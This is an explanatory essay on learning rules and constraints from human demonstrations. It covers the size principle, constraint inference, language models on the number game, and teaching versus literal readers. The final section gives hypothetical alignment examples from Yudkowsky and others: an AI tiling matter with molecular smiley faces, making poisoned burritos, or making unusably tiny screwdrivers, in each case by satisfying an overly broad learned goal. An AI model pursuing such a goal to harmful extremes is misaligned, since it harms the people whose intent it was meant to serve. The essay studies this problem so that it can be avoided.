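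The researchers' settings show why. A rule could include up to five clauses about threats and four about points to visit, and the prior gave each clause an 80 percent chance of being in the rule. Suppose all nine are in the rule and the order of the visits is already clear. The size-blind learner's odds on each clause stay at 4 to 1 however many demonstrations it gets, so the complete rule has a probability of 0.8^9, or 13 percent, and the other 511 combinations share the rest. With the size-based likelihood, the odds on each clause reach 128 to 1 after five demonstrations, and the complete rule's probability rises to 93 percent.

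But counting clauses is only a rough substitute for counting what a rule allows. Suppose that a person with no rule to follow is equally likely to do things in any order. The two methods then give different support to a rule that fixes the order completely:

| Items in a fixed order | Ordering clauses | Support per demonstration, counting clauses | Support per demonstration, counting possible orders |
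|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 8 | 28 | 268 million | 40,320 |

*Support is the likelihood ratio over a rule that leaves the order free.*

The clause count is too high for longer sequences because it includes clauses that follow from others. If A comes before B and B before C, then "A before C" excludes nothing further, yet it still doubles the likelihood. A clause about a threat also doubles the likelihood, whether the threat blocks the obvious route or is in a corner where nobody would go. Shah and colleagues offer the count as a substitute when the designer doesn't know how likely each course of action is.

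### Setting the table

A learner that favours rules with more clauses may add clauses that the true rule doesn't contain. Shah and colleagues call an ordering "extra" if the system requires it but the true rule doesn't. In a second simulation, three of five points had a fixed order and the other two could come at any position. With ten or more demonstrations, the true rule was among the system's five most probable under each of two priors over orderings, one of which favoured long sequences.

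*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a table with up to eight pieces. They had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece and put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. With one prior, the true rule was always among the top five. After all 71 demonstrations, the most probable rule under the prior that leaned towards long sequences also required the fork to go down before the spoon.

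Nobody had asked for that clause, but only four of the 71 demonstrations broke it. The method treats each violation as noise and applies a fixed penalty, so four were too few to remove the clause. The size principle also assumes independent examples, and 71 demonstrations from six people are not independent if each person has a usual way of laying a table. Suppose each person always used one order, chosen at random from those the true rule allows. We should then expect about two of the 25 unconstrained pairs of pieces to come in the same order for all six people, compared with none if the 71 demonstrations were independent.

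Shah and colleagues report over 90 percent similarity between the inferred and true rules, in simulation and at the dinner table. They measure similarity as the number of clauses the two rules share, divided by the number that appear in either. A rule can therefore score above 90 percent and still include a false requirement. For example, the true dinner-table rule has 12 clauses, so a rule with all of these plus "fork before spoon" scores 12/13, or 92 percent.

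The researchers note that extra orderings don't lead to incorrect behaviour. This is true if a robot lays the table itself and always puts the fork down first, but a robot that judged other people's work by the same rule would reject four of the 71 acceptable demonstrations.

Examples of failure don't necessarily remove the surplus clauses. The 2019 paper also applied the method to 24 simulated air-combat missions, which an expert had marked as meeting or failing each of three objectives. For the objective of losing no more than a quarter of friendly aircraft, the inferred rule also required shooting down 75 percent of the enemy fighters and releasing the strike aircraft's weapons. Neither was necessary, but both often happened in missions that met the objective. The rules still predicted the expert's verdicts on new missions better than neural networks did (a score of 0.88 against 0.48 for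 this objective, where 1 is perfect).

### Forbidding what we expected but never saw

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure a hypothesis's size by behaviour instead of clauses. Their system is given the person's ordinary goal, such as reaching a place by a short route, and learns which constraints she is also obeying. A constraint forbids a location, an action or a feature of the surroundings.

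They start from the maximum-entropy likelihood. Under a set of constraints C, the forbidden courses of action drop out of the normalising constant Z, which adds up the exponentials of reward over everything the person could do. For N demonstrations that all obey C,

P(demonstrations | C) = Π exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)^N

If any demonstration disobeys C, the probability is zero. The rewards of the demonstrations are the same whatever C is, so the most likely constraints are the ones that make Z(C) smallest without excluding a demonstration. If p is the probability that an unconstrained person would have done something C forbids, then Z(C) = (1 − p)Z, and the constraints raise the likelihood by

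(1/(1 − p))^N

The best constraint is therefore the one that forbids the behaviour we most expected and never saw.

If the woman with one café next door and three distant ones wants any café and cares about the walk, she should go next door 87 percent of the time (with β = 1 and the costs used earlier). If she goes to the same distant café three times, the constraint "not the one next door" multiplies the likelihood by about 456. Forbidding one of the other distant cafés by itself adds only 14 percent, because she was unlikely to go there anyway. But once the café next door is forbidden, the three distant ones share all the probability, so forbidding the other two multiplies the likelihood by a further 27. The total is about 12,300, the same support that "only that café" had earlier, because the constraints now rule out every other café.

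Likelihood alone therefore always favours forbidding everything the person didn't do, as Scobee and Sastry point out. This is the planning version of the hypothesis "only 16, 8, 2 and 64" in the number game. They avoid this result by considering only simple constraints, each covering a single location, action or feature. Their algorithm adds constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that excludes the largest share of the predicted behaviour. It stops when the next constraint would improve the match between predicted and demonstrated behaviour by too little.

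Scobee and Sastry measure the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A new constraint lowers it by −log(1 − p), where p is the share of the behaviour still expected that the constraint excludes. They set a threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm adds a constraint only if p is at least 9.5 percent. They chose this measure because it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, but this also means one visit to a distant café counts for as much as a hundred visits. After one visit, the algorithm would forbid the other three cafés, since each exclusion easily passes the threshold.

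More demonstrations help because they make it less likely that an action is missing only by chance. If a person does something on 9.5 percent of trips, there is a 37 percent chance that it never appears in ten trips, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance that it never appears in a hundred.

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where agents tried to reach a goal by a short path. As expected, the share of false constraints fell with more demonstrations and rose with lower thresholds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints reproduced the demonstrated behaviour closely, but many were false. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, all the inferred constraints in the paper's example were true. The algorithm missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would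 rarely make that move even if it were allowed.

They also recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor, after first learning the ordinary reward from walks without it. The algorithm found only some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three others. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle but risked adding more false squares.

### When someone breaks the rule once

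A forbidden action has a probability of zero, so a single exception rules out a constraint. Suppose the woman makes twenty trips, nineteen to distant cafés and one next door on a day of heavy rain. Her behaviour still needs explaining, since an unconstrained person would go next door about seventeen times, but the rule "never the café next door" now has a likelihood of zero. A softer rule, that she avoids it 95 percent of the time, is more than a million billion times as likely as no rule. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that every demonstration has to comply with the constraints, and that their method may otherwise learn a less restrictive set.

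A method from Berkeley handles exceptions more gracefully. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, give a rule credit only if the demonstrations satisfy it more often than random actions would. Let s be the share of the n demonstrations that satisfy the rule, and q the probability that random actions satisfy it. The rule's support is then proportional to

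exp(n × [s ln(s/q) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − q))]), if s is at least q, and zero otherwise.

When every demonstration complies, this reduces to (1/q)^n, which is the size principle with q as the size. If random actions satisfy a rule one time in ten, ten compliant demonstrations give it a support of ten billion. If nine of the ten comply, the support is still about 43 million. If only one complies, which is the rate expected by chance, the support is 1.

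Comparing demonstrations with random behaviour causes a different problem, because people who are good at a task satisfy many rules just by being competent. In Scobee and Sastry's grid, a random walker choosing among eight directions has a 26 percent chance of taking ten steps without moving up and to the left. Each sensible ten-step route would therefore multiply the support for a ban on that move by about 3.8, even if no such ban existed. Scobee and Sastry's method gives the ban almost no support, because it compares the demonstrations with what someone pursuing the known goal would do.

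Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also prove that when rules are nested and the same demonstrations satisfy all of them, their method always picks the narrowest. The formula doesn't favour natural rules over contrived ones, so the list of candidates has to serve as the prior. They tested the method on a simulated robot that had already been given two rules, to reach a charging tile and to avoid lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it not to charge while wet. From 930 candidates, the algorithm picked exactly the intended rule, that after touching water the robot must visit a drying tile before charging. This is one example with a hand-made list, so it shows that the method can succeed but not how often it will.

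*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later replaced the list with an infinite family of simple machines that accept or reject a course of action. The method searches for a machine that has a short description and makes the demonstrations probable. It repeatedly finds a path whose acceptance or rejection would make the demonstrations more probable, then looks for a small machine that accepts or rejects that path accordingly. The researchers report identifying a task from one or two demonstrations. As in the number game, a preference for simplicity limits the preference for narrow hypotheses.

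### Later work on constraints that are too tight

Learning constraints from behaviour is now called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, or inverse constraint learning. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) extended Scobee and Sastry's approach to settings with too many states to list. The paper illustrates the problem with two bridges, the shorter of which has a lion on it. An expert takes the longer bridge, and an agent with no information about the lion should learn to do the same.

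The system trains a neural network to predict whether each action is allowed in each state. The network tends to overfit when data is limited, so training includes a penalty for forbidding actions. This penalty counteracts the likelihood term, which favours tighter constraints, and the designer sets the balance between the two.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to worlds where actions don't always have the intended result. In a simulation with 100 demonstrations, the first five constraints the method chose were true. The sixth was false and lay on the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered. The method also infers how much risk the demonstrator accepts, and the likelihood is always highest at the lowest tolerance that the demonstrations permit. This resembles the MIN rule, which chooses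 the smallest hypothesis that fits. The method will therefore treat a driver who has had no reason to take a larger risk as one who would refuse to.

A constraint can also be too tight because it covers the wrong set of states. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods learn to forbid every state from which breaking the constraint has become unavoidable, which is a larger set than the constraint itself. A car doing 100 kilometres an hour a few metres from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but careful drivers are never in that position, so a system trained on their driving will forbid it. The learnt constraint would be too strict for a car with better brakes and too lenient for one with worse brakes. The paper concludes that such constraints don't transfer straightforwardly to a system with different dynamics.

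Some recent systems use better evidence. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a method that infers one constraint from experts doing several tasks. This should help with over-tight constraints, because a place that experts have no reason to enter during one task may be on the best route for another. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) instead uses a method that chooses the start and goal of each new demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the constraint. For the woman, this would mean inviting her to a meeting beside a café she has never visited.

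*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns a safe policy by combining expected reward with the safety of each state. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses the case where nobody can supply examples of violations, and its test cases include a quadcopter.

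*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) studies physically coupled pairs of robots, in which one robot's adjustments reveal the other's limits. With two mobile robot arms, the error in the inferred constraints fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight. With fixed arms, observing both robots roughly halved the error compared with observing only the constrained one. But the error measure counts a false constraint and a missed one equally, so these figures don't show whether the early mistakes made the constraints too tight or too loose. There is still little direct evidence on how often modern systems forbid too much.

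### Language models given a few examples

A language model might learn something like the size principle from human text, even though nobody writes it into the model. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on the number game and on a version with cities. The models saw up to four examples and answered yes or no about further cases. The researchers checked how closely the answers matched the smallest hypothesis that fitted the examples, and whether the match improved with more examples.

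One set of examples was 93, 43, 83 and 53. All are odd, but all also end in 3. There are fifty odd numbers up to 100 and ten that end in 3, so the examples favour the narrower rule by 5^4, or 625 to 1. People strongly preferred the narrower rule, but GPT-4o did not when asked the plain question.

The pattern was similar across the 146 sets of numbers and 181 sets of cities. With the plain question, most models did no better than answering at random, and extra examples made little difference. They mostly said yes too often. Llama 3 8B accepted 85 percent of the numbers, while people accepted 24 percent. GPT-4o scored 0.98 out of 1 on questions such as whether a number is even, so ignorance of the numbers doesn't explain its errors.

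GPT-4o narrowed its answers much as people do once the prompt listed the relevant properties of the examples and of the number in question. The other models improved less consistently, and Gemma 2 9B showed no clear pattern. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the models need access to the possible hypotheses. But a model could also do well with such a prompt just by counting the listed properties a new number shares with the examples, without considering how many numbers each property covers.

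Bazigaran and Sohn found nearly the opposite error in o1-mini, a model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. After a single example, it rarely accepted any other number. They compared its answers and people's with several versions of Tenenbaum's model:

| Version of the model | Distance from people's answers | Distance from o1-mini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, standard prior | 0.36 | 0.56 |
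| Full model, best-fitting prior | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Likelihood ignores size | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Likelihood only, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

*0 means identical answers and 1 means completely different ones. The figures are averages over 255 sets of one to four numbers.*

The version without a prior, which amounts to the MIN rule, fitted o1-mini best. When 15 is the only example, the smallest hypothesis is the set containing only 15. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the full model as people were.

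Removing size from the likelihood hardly changed the fit to people's answers, so on these data the prior and the averaging over hypotheses explain much more of those answers than the size principle does. This is consistent with the finding that people favour the smallest rule more strongly as examples accumulate, because the averages include sets with only one or two numbers, where size has little effect.

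A designer can also combine a language model with explicit probability calculations, so that the system doesn't rely on the language model to weigh the hypotheses. Padmanabhan and colleagues say that *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) presents such a hybrid, and that the hybrid's answers correlate strongly with people's.

Other studies show that models are biased towards simple concepts, which is different from being biased towards small ones. Wang and McCoy (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, found that models did better on concepts with shorter logical descriptions.

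Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, studied the internal representations of five small models as they read lists of four words from a category such as birds or sports. Averaging the representations of the four words and then amplifying certain features predicted much of the list's effect on the models' internal state. The same amplification worked for categories left out of the fitting. Such a process might narrow a concept without comparing the sizes of hypotheses, because averaging preserves features common to all the examples and weakens the others. But the experiment only compared members of a category with non-members, so it doesn't show whether the models would choose the category "Texan cities" over the broader "American cities".

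The models that narrowed too little or too much date from 2024 or earlier. Models of late 2026 are far more capable and may not make either error. The tests also used lists of numbers, cities and other words, not records of what someone did. In the number game, the model reads that a program produced the examples, so strong sampling is a reasonable assumption. It would be a mistake for a model to narrow just as readily from the café's loyalty-card records, but a test that always presents the examples as a program's output can't detect that mistake.

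## Does it matter whether the person is trying to teach?

Suppose the woman hires an assistant and takes him along on three mornings to show him where to get her coffee. The town has four equally convenient cafés, and she goes to café A each time. If she were happy with coffee from any of them, she could have shown this by visiting a different one each day. Her three visits are therefore stronger evidence for "only A" than they would be if she had just been getting her own coffee.

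*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point with numbers. A teacher who wants to convey the concept "even numbers" could show 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. Random draws with replacement are equally likely to produce either set, but the second is much better for teaching because a learner who sees only 2s will probably think the concept is the number 2.

### How a teacher's choices narrow the inference

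Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe teaching with two equations. The teacher picks data d according to how strongly they would make the learner believe the true hypothesis h, and the learner interprets the data as coming from such a teacher:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. At zero, she picks at random from whatever fits the concept, and at very high values she always picks the best. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1.

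Each equation depends on the other, so the calculation needs a starting point. It begins with a learner who thinks the examples are random, works out what a teacher would show that learner, then what a learner who expects such a teacher would conclude, and repeats these steps until the answers stop changing. There can be more than one solution, and the starting point determines which one the calculation reaches. Shafto and colleagues don't claim that people go through these steps in their heads.

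In the café example, suppose "only A" and "any café" start out equally plausible. To an assistant who doesn't realise he is being taught, one visit to A favours "only A" by 4 to 1, which leaves "any café" a probability of 1/5. A visit to any of the other three cafés would make him certain of "any café". A teacher with the broad goal would therefore choose A with probability (1/5)/(1/5 + 3), or 1 in 16, while a teacher with the narrow goal would always choose it. An assistant who allows for how the teacher chooses gets odds of 16 to 1 from the same visit. Further rounds of this reasoning raise the odds to 52 to 1, then 160 to 1, with no upper limit.

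In this example, if she planned all three visits as a single lesson, one round of allowing for teaching squares the odds, raising them from 64 to 1 to 4,096 to 1. If she was only getting her own coffee, 64 to 1 was the right figure, and the assistant is much too sure of himself.

Teaching also changes the answer to the rectangle problem. A learner who sees only two examples and thinks they are random should leave a wide margin around them. But a teacher would place them in opposite corners, so a learner who knows this should draw the tightest rectangle that contains both. The MIN rule does this, so it is about right for two examples from a teacher, although it is too conservative for two random ones.

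Shafto and colleagues tested this with 73 students. Eighteen of them first chose points to teach someone a rectangle. When they picked points inside it, they strongly favoured the corners (0.87 against 0.13 elsewhere, after adjusting for area). These 18 and another 26 then guessed rectangles from points they were told a teacher had chosen, and they tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners. The other 29, who chose their own points and learned whether each was inside, showed no such tendency. No teacher had really chosen the points, so the learners' beliefs about the source affected their answers, as in Xu and Tenenbaum's study of who picks the examples.

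A teacher's examples also depend on one another. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) describes how people taught text patterns by giving strings that did or didn't match. The helpful examples came in clusters, and their order mattered. The size principle assumes independent draws, so raising the likelihood to the power of the number of examples would misjudge the evidence here. The paper shows that adding a model of teaching to an existing learning algorithm lets it use these clusters.

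### What children stop looking for

A learner who trusts a teacher can treat what the teacher leaves out as evidence. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy with four hidden functions: a squeaker, a light, a music pad and a mirror. One group saw an experimenter deliberately demonstrate the squeaker. A second saw her break off just after the demonstration, a third saw her set off the squeaker as if by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. All the children then played with the toy for as long as they liked.

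| What the child saw | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full demonstration | 119 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| An interrupted demonstration | 180 | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| An apparent accident | 133 | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Children who had seen the full demonstration explored less and found fewer of the toy's other functions. They seem to have reasoned that a helpful adult who knew of more functions would have shown them. An adult who finds the squeaker by accident, or has to stop early, gives no such reason to think the toy does nothing else. The children's inference was sensible, but it was wrong because the experimenter knew about all four functions and had deliberately shown only one.

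In a second experiment with 64 children, some watched the experimenter say she liked making the toy squeak and then make it squeak for her own enjoyment. These children later found an average of 1.00 of the toy's other functions, compared with 0.50 among children she had taught directly. Children who watched her teach another child found 0.75, and those who watched her teach a parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that the children thought a lesson for another child would suit them too, whereas a lesson for an adult might leave out things the children didn't know. The researchers can't rule out that the children simply paid less attention when the learner was a parent.

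A system that mistook the woman's ordinary coffee runs for lessons would make the children's mistake with less justification. Even though she was not trying to show it anything, it would conclude that she had shown it everything she liked.

### What people do differently when they are showing

People change their behaviour when they want someone to learn from it. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. One goal was above and to the right of the start, and another was in the lower right corner. Going right and then up would at first look like a move towards the lower goal, so going up first was clearer. Half the participants only had to reach the goal, while the other half earned a bonus if a partner could work out where it was. Across two of the goals, those offered the bonus took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 rounds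 out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the rest. They took it more often even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway.

The second experiment used coloured tiles. Yellow was the goal, white was always safe, and orange, purple and cyan could each be either safe or worth minus two points, which made eight possible reward functions. Ho and colleagues analysed 58 people, who each completed one round with each function. The half who were only doing the task took efficient routes. The other half knew that someone would watch them and then use what that person learned on a different grid. They walked over more of the safe colours and often went back and forth between them, returning to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those only doing the task. They lost hardly any points by doing so.

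A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which had no model of teaching, inferred the rewards more accurately from people who were trying to teach than from people who were not. A learner can therefore benefit from teaching without modelling it. How much more it gains by assuming that the person is teaching depends on whether that assumption is correct.

### Two ways to misread someone

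Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal person, who acts simply to achieve her goal, from a pedagogic person, who acts so that an observer will learn it. A literal reader assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic reader assumes she is teaching. Milli and Dragan ask whether it is worse to read a pedagogic person literally or a literal person pedagogically.

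Their example is a robot that has to infer whether people may walk on the grass, given that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to walk on either, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that she can. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

Suppose the robot sees someone walking on the pavement, and beforehand thought the grass was equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. A literal reader considers walking on the pavement twice as probable if the grass is forbidden, so it gives that a probability of 2/3. A pedagogic reader is certain that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it if it were allowed. The literal reader's conclusion is too weak if the person was teaching, but if she just happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic reader has inferred a narrower goal than her behaviour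 supports.

The difference affects the robot's guesses if most lawns are open to walkers. Suppose the robot knows that four in five are. A literal reader who sees someone on the pavement still thinks walking on the grass is probably allowed, by odds of 2 to 1, while a pedagogic reader concludes that it is forbidden.

| Person | Reader | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 100% |
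| Pedagogic | Literal | 80% |
| Literal | Literal | 80% |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 60% |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings always come in this order, apart from ties, in any task where the person and the robot share the same score. The proof has three steps:

1. A pedagogic reader gives the best possible response to a pedagogic person, so a literal reader can't do better with her.
2. A pedagogic person adapts her behaviour to help a literal reader, so that reader does at least as well with her as with a literal person.
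3. A literal reader gives the best possible response to a literal person, so a pedagogic reader can't do better with her.

It follows that reading a literal person as a teacher never gives a better result than reading a teacher literally. The proof holds even if people aren't good teachers, as long as their attempts to teach a literal reader do no harm and each reader has an accurate model of the kind of person it expects.

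The theorem does not settle which reader to build, because it compares two mismatches that involve different people, whereas a designer must choose one reader for both kinds of people. On the lawns, the literal reader is right 80 percent of the time with either kind of person. The pedagogic reader is right 100 percent of the time with people who are teaching and 60 percent of the time with people who aren't, so it does better on average if more than half the people are teaching. The proof does imply that the literal reader's worse result is never below the pedagogic reader's. A designer who can't tell how many people are teaching, and wants to guard against the worse result, therefore has a reason to prefer the literal reader.

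### The theorem meets real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested both readers on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each reader started with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions, updated them after every step and selected the most probable function at the end. Random guessing would be right one time in eight. The pedagogic reader modelled people as valuing both points and each increase in the probability that a literal reader would assign to the true rewards. Its settings came from earlier work that had fitted the model to people's demonstrations.

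As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic reader was least accurate with people who were only doing the task. Its accuracy with them was significantly lower than the literal reader's accuracy with people who were teaching. But the literal reader also did slightly better than the pedagogic reader with people who were teaching, though that difference could be due to chance. The pedagogic reader should have had a clear advantage with teachers, and it did when the researchers replaced the real teachers with simulated ones that followed the model exactly.

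One explanation is that people vary. The literal model better described 89.7 percent of those who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 percent of those who were meant to be teaching. The other 30 percent acted more like people with no audience. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the pedagogic reader's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the literal reader's hardly changed.

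In another model, each person sometimes takes a pedagogic step and sometimes a literal one. An even split best fitted the group as a whole. When every simulated person followed that split, the pedagogic reader was right 97 percent of the time, but this fell to 90 percent when each simulated person had the proportion estimated for a real person. Differences between people therefore reduced the reader's accuracy more than the same amount of inconsistency spread evenly among them.

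Even at 90 percent, the pedagogic reader would still have done better than the literal one. Milli and Dragan acknowledge that this variation therefore explains only part of the result. They conclude that people must also depart from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified, and that these departures hurt the pedagogic reader more than the literal one.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

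Milli and Dragan found that the pedagogic reader's guesses about the rewards didn't improve when they gave it a more accurate model of how people teach. This model mixed the two kinds of step, and it predicted the real teachers much better than either pure model, even when only one step in a hundred came from the other kind.

They prove with a small example that one model can predict behaviour better than another but be worse for inferring goals. In terms of the café town, suppose we know what nine people wanted and where they went. Three wanted coffee, and two of them went to a café and one to a hotel. Six wanted warmth, and two of them went to the hotel and four to the library. One model predicts that people who want warmth choose the library two times in three, which is exactly right. Another predicts that they choose the hotel two times in three. Both models are right about the people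 who wanted coffee.

The accurate model makes the nine choices four times as probable. But for someone seen at the hotel, if both goals start out equally likely, it gives even odds on coffee and warmth. The inaccurate model favours warmth by 2 to 1, and two of the three people at the hotel did want warmth. The probability of getting all nine goals right is 0.125 with the accurate model and 0.148 with the inaccurate one. (The paper prints a lower figure for the second model because of a slip in an exponent, but its conclusion holds.)

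This example relies on a mistaken prior. Twice as many people wanted warmth as coffee, but the reader didn't expect this, and the second model's error happens to compensate. With the correct prior, the accurate model also infers better, by 0.148 to 0.128. In the tile experiment, all eight reward functions came up equally often and the readers assumed they would, so a mistaken prior can't explain the result there.

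A more likely explanation comes from writing Bayes' rule as

P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal) = P(goal | behaviour) × P(behaviour)

With the prior fixed, a model can predict behaviour better either by identifying the goal more accurately or by better describing what people do whatever their goal is. For instance, many teachers pace back and forth. A model that learns this habit will predict their steps better, but may be no better, or even worse, at inferring which colours they mean to point out.

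### When both sides expect teaching

The pedagogic reader has the most to gain when the person knows that it will interpret her actions as lessons. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this situation as a game in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. The paper proves that acting as she would alone is not always best for the pair.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, worked out solutions to such a game in a simulated kitchen. In one case the person wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. Instead of adding spinach, she waits. A literal robot learns too little from this to revise its belief. From the same actions, a robot that expects her to be informative infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, and it switches to soup.

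With four possible recipes, the gains were large unless the person's choices were very noisy:

| How reliably the person chooses well | Neither allows for teaching | Both allow for teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

*Share of meals that the pair cooked correctly. A higher β means fewer poor choices.*

These people were simulated, and they behaved exactly as the robot expected. The comparison also changes both sides at once, so it does not show what happens if only the robot expects teaching. Fisac and colleagues also point out that a pair may settle on any of several conventions. Pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or, if both sides understand it that way, "fetch the red one". A robot and a person with different conventions would misunderstand each other even though both were trying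 to communicate.

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, varied the teacher and the learner separately, using simulated robots that stack blocks. The score combines how often the learner identifies the goal with how often it can achieve it. With 100 demonstrations per goal, an ordinary teacher and an ordinary learner scored 0.15. Changing only the teacher raised this to 0.31, changing only the learner raised it to 0.52, and changing both raised it to 0.62. With 1,000 demonstrations the benefit was smaller, from 0.70 to 0.82.

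The improved learner did better with an ordinary teacher than the ordinary learner did with an improved one. This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan, because the improved learner doesn't assume that anyone is teaching. It practises acting in ways that would let it recognise its own goals, then uses the resulting skills to interpret the teacher. It has no model of the teacher, so it can't be wrong about whether the teacher is trying to help.

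Experiments with real people also provide some evidence. Yuan (2022) reports tests of a robot system that infers people's values by assuming their feedback is cooperative, and explains its own decisions to them. People and robots came to understand each other in real time. Because communication went both ways, the success can't be credited to the assumption about feedback alone.

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) tested people on 464 coloured-tile demonstrations. Each observer judged which colours were safe, and some were first told that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Real teaching multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, while being told that the demonstrator was communicating multiplied them by only about 1.14. There was no clear sign that being told this helped less when it was untrue. However, it raised observers' confidence about as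 much as real teaching did.

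## What goes wrong when the inferred goal is too broad?

A teacher can only show examples from situations she has thought of. A system that later has more options than she had may find outcomes that fit all her examples but that she would never have wanted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with an early proposal to give an AI good goals by training it on smiling faces as examples of what it should bring about. The simplest rule that separates smiling faces from everything else in the training set might depend only on their shape. Microscopic smiley faces built from molecules have that shape too, and a given amount of matter makes far more of them than of living, smiling people. A powerful system that followed the rule might turn everything within reach into tiny smiley faces.

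Yudkowsky's remedy is a conservative concept, a simple rule that covers the known positive examples and as few other things as possible. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives an example in which the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not.

| Rule | Simple? | Numbers from 1 to 100 it allows |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Yes | 50 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | 9 |
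| Primes from 3 to 19 | Slightly less | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | No | 4 |

The middle two rules are conservative concepts. The first also accepts −1 and 9 to the power of 999, which are very unlike the examples, and the last would never let a system produce anything new. A reader of the page objected that, with so few examples, listing them is hardly more complicated than a rule that has to define primes.

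If the four numbers were random draws from the category, the size principle would also favour "odd numbers from 3 to 19" over all odd numbers up to 100, by about 950 to 1. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on random draws. Nobody collecting photographs of smiles could have photographed a molecular smiley face, so its absence from the training set is no evidence that the designers would reject it. The designers would exclude it as a precaution.

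### Poisonous burritos

Yudkowsky's second example is an AI that must make a burrito that is safe to eat, after seeing five burritos and five other things. If none of the ten is poisonous, the system has no reason to add "and not poisonous" to its rule, because the shorter rule already classifies them all correctly. The designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a bad example. The system might then learn to avoid that toxin but not ricin, and if they added a ricin example too, it might still use radioactive iodine. A conservative concept is meant to spare the designers from thinking of every poison. None of the good burritos contained poison, so a rule that stays close to them should exclude poisoned ones.

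A rule can be almost perfect on ordinary cases and still be dangerous when a system searches for the best case. Suppose one in a million of the objects that a rule accepts is harmful, and the harmful ones score highest on whatever the system is maximising, such as cheapness. The system will then choose a harmful object whenever its search includes one. The chance of this is about 0.1 percent if the system compares a thousand accepted objects at random, and 99.995 percent if it compares ten million.

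When an inferred goal is too broad, harmful outcomes can satisfy it, and they can easily score highest. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. They give the example of a system that makes screwdrivers. Tiny screwdrivers are cheaper and easier to produce, so a system whose concept of a screwdriver doesn't include size may make them too small to use.

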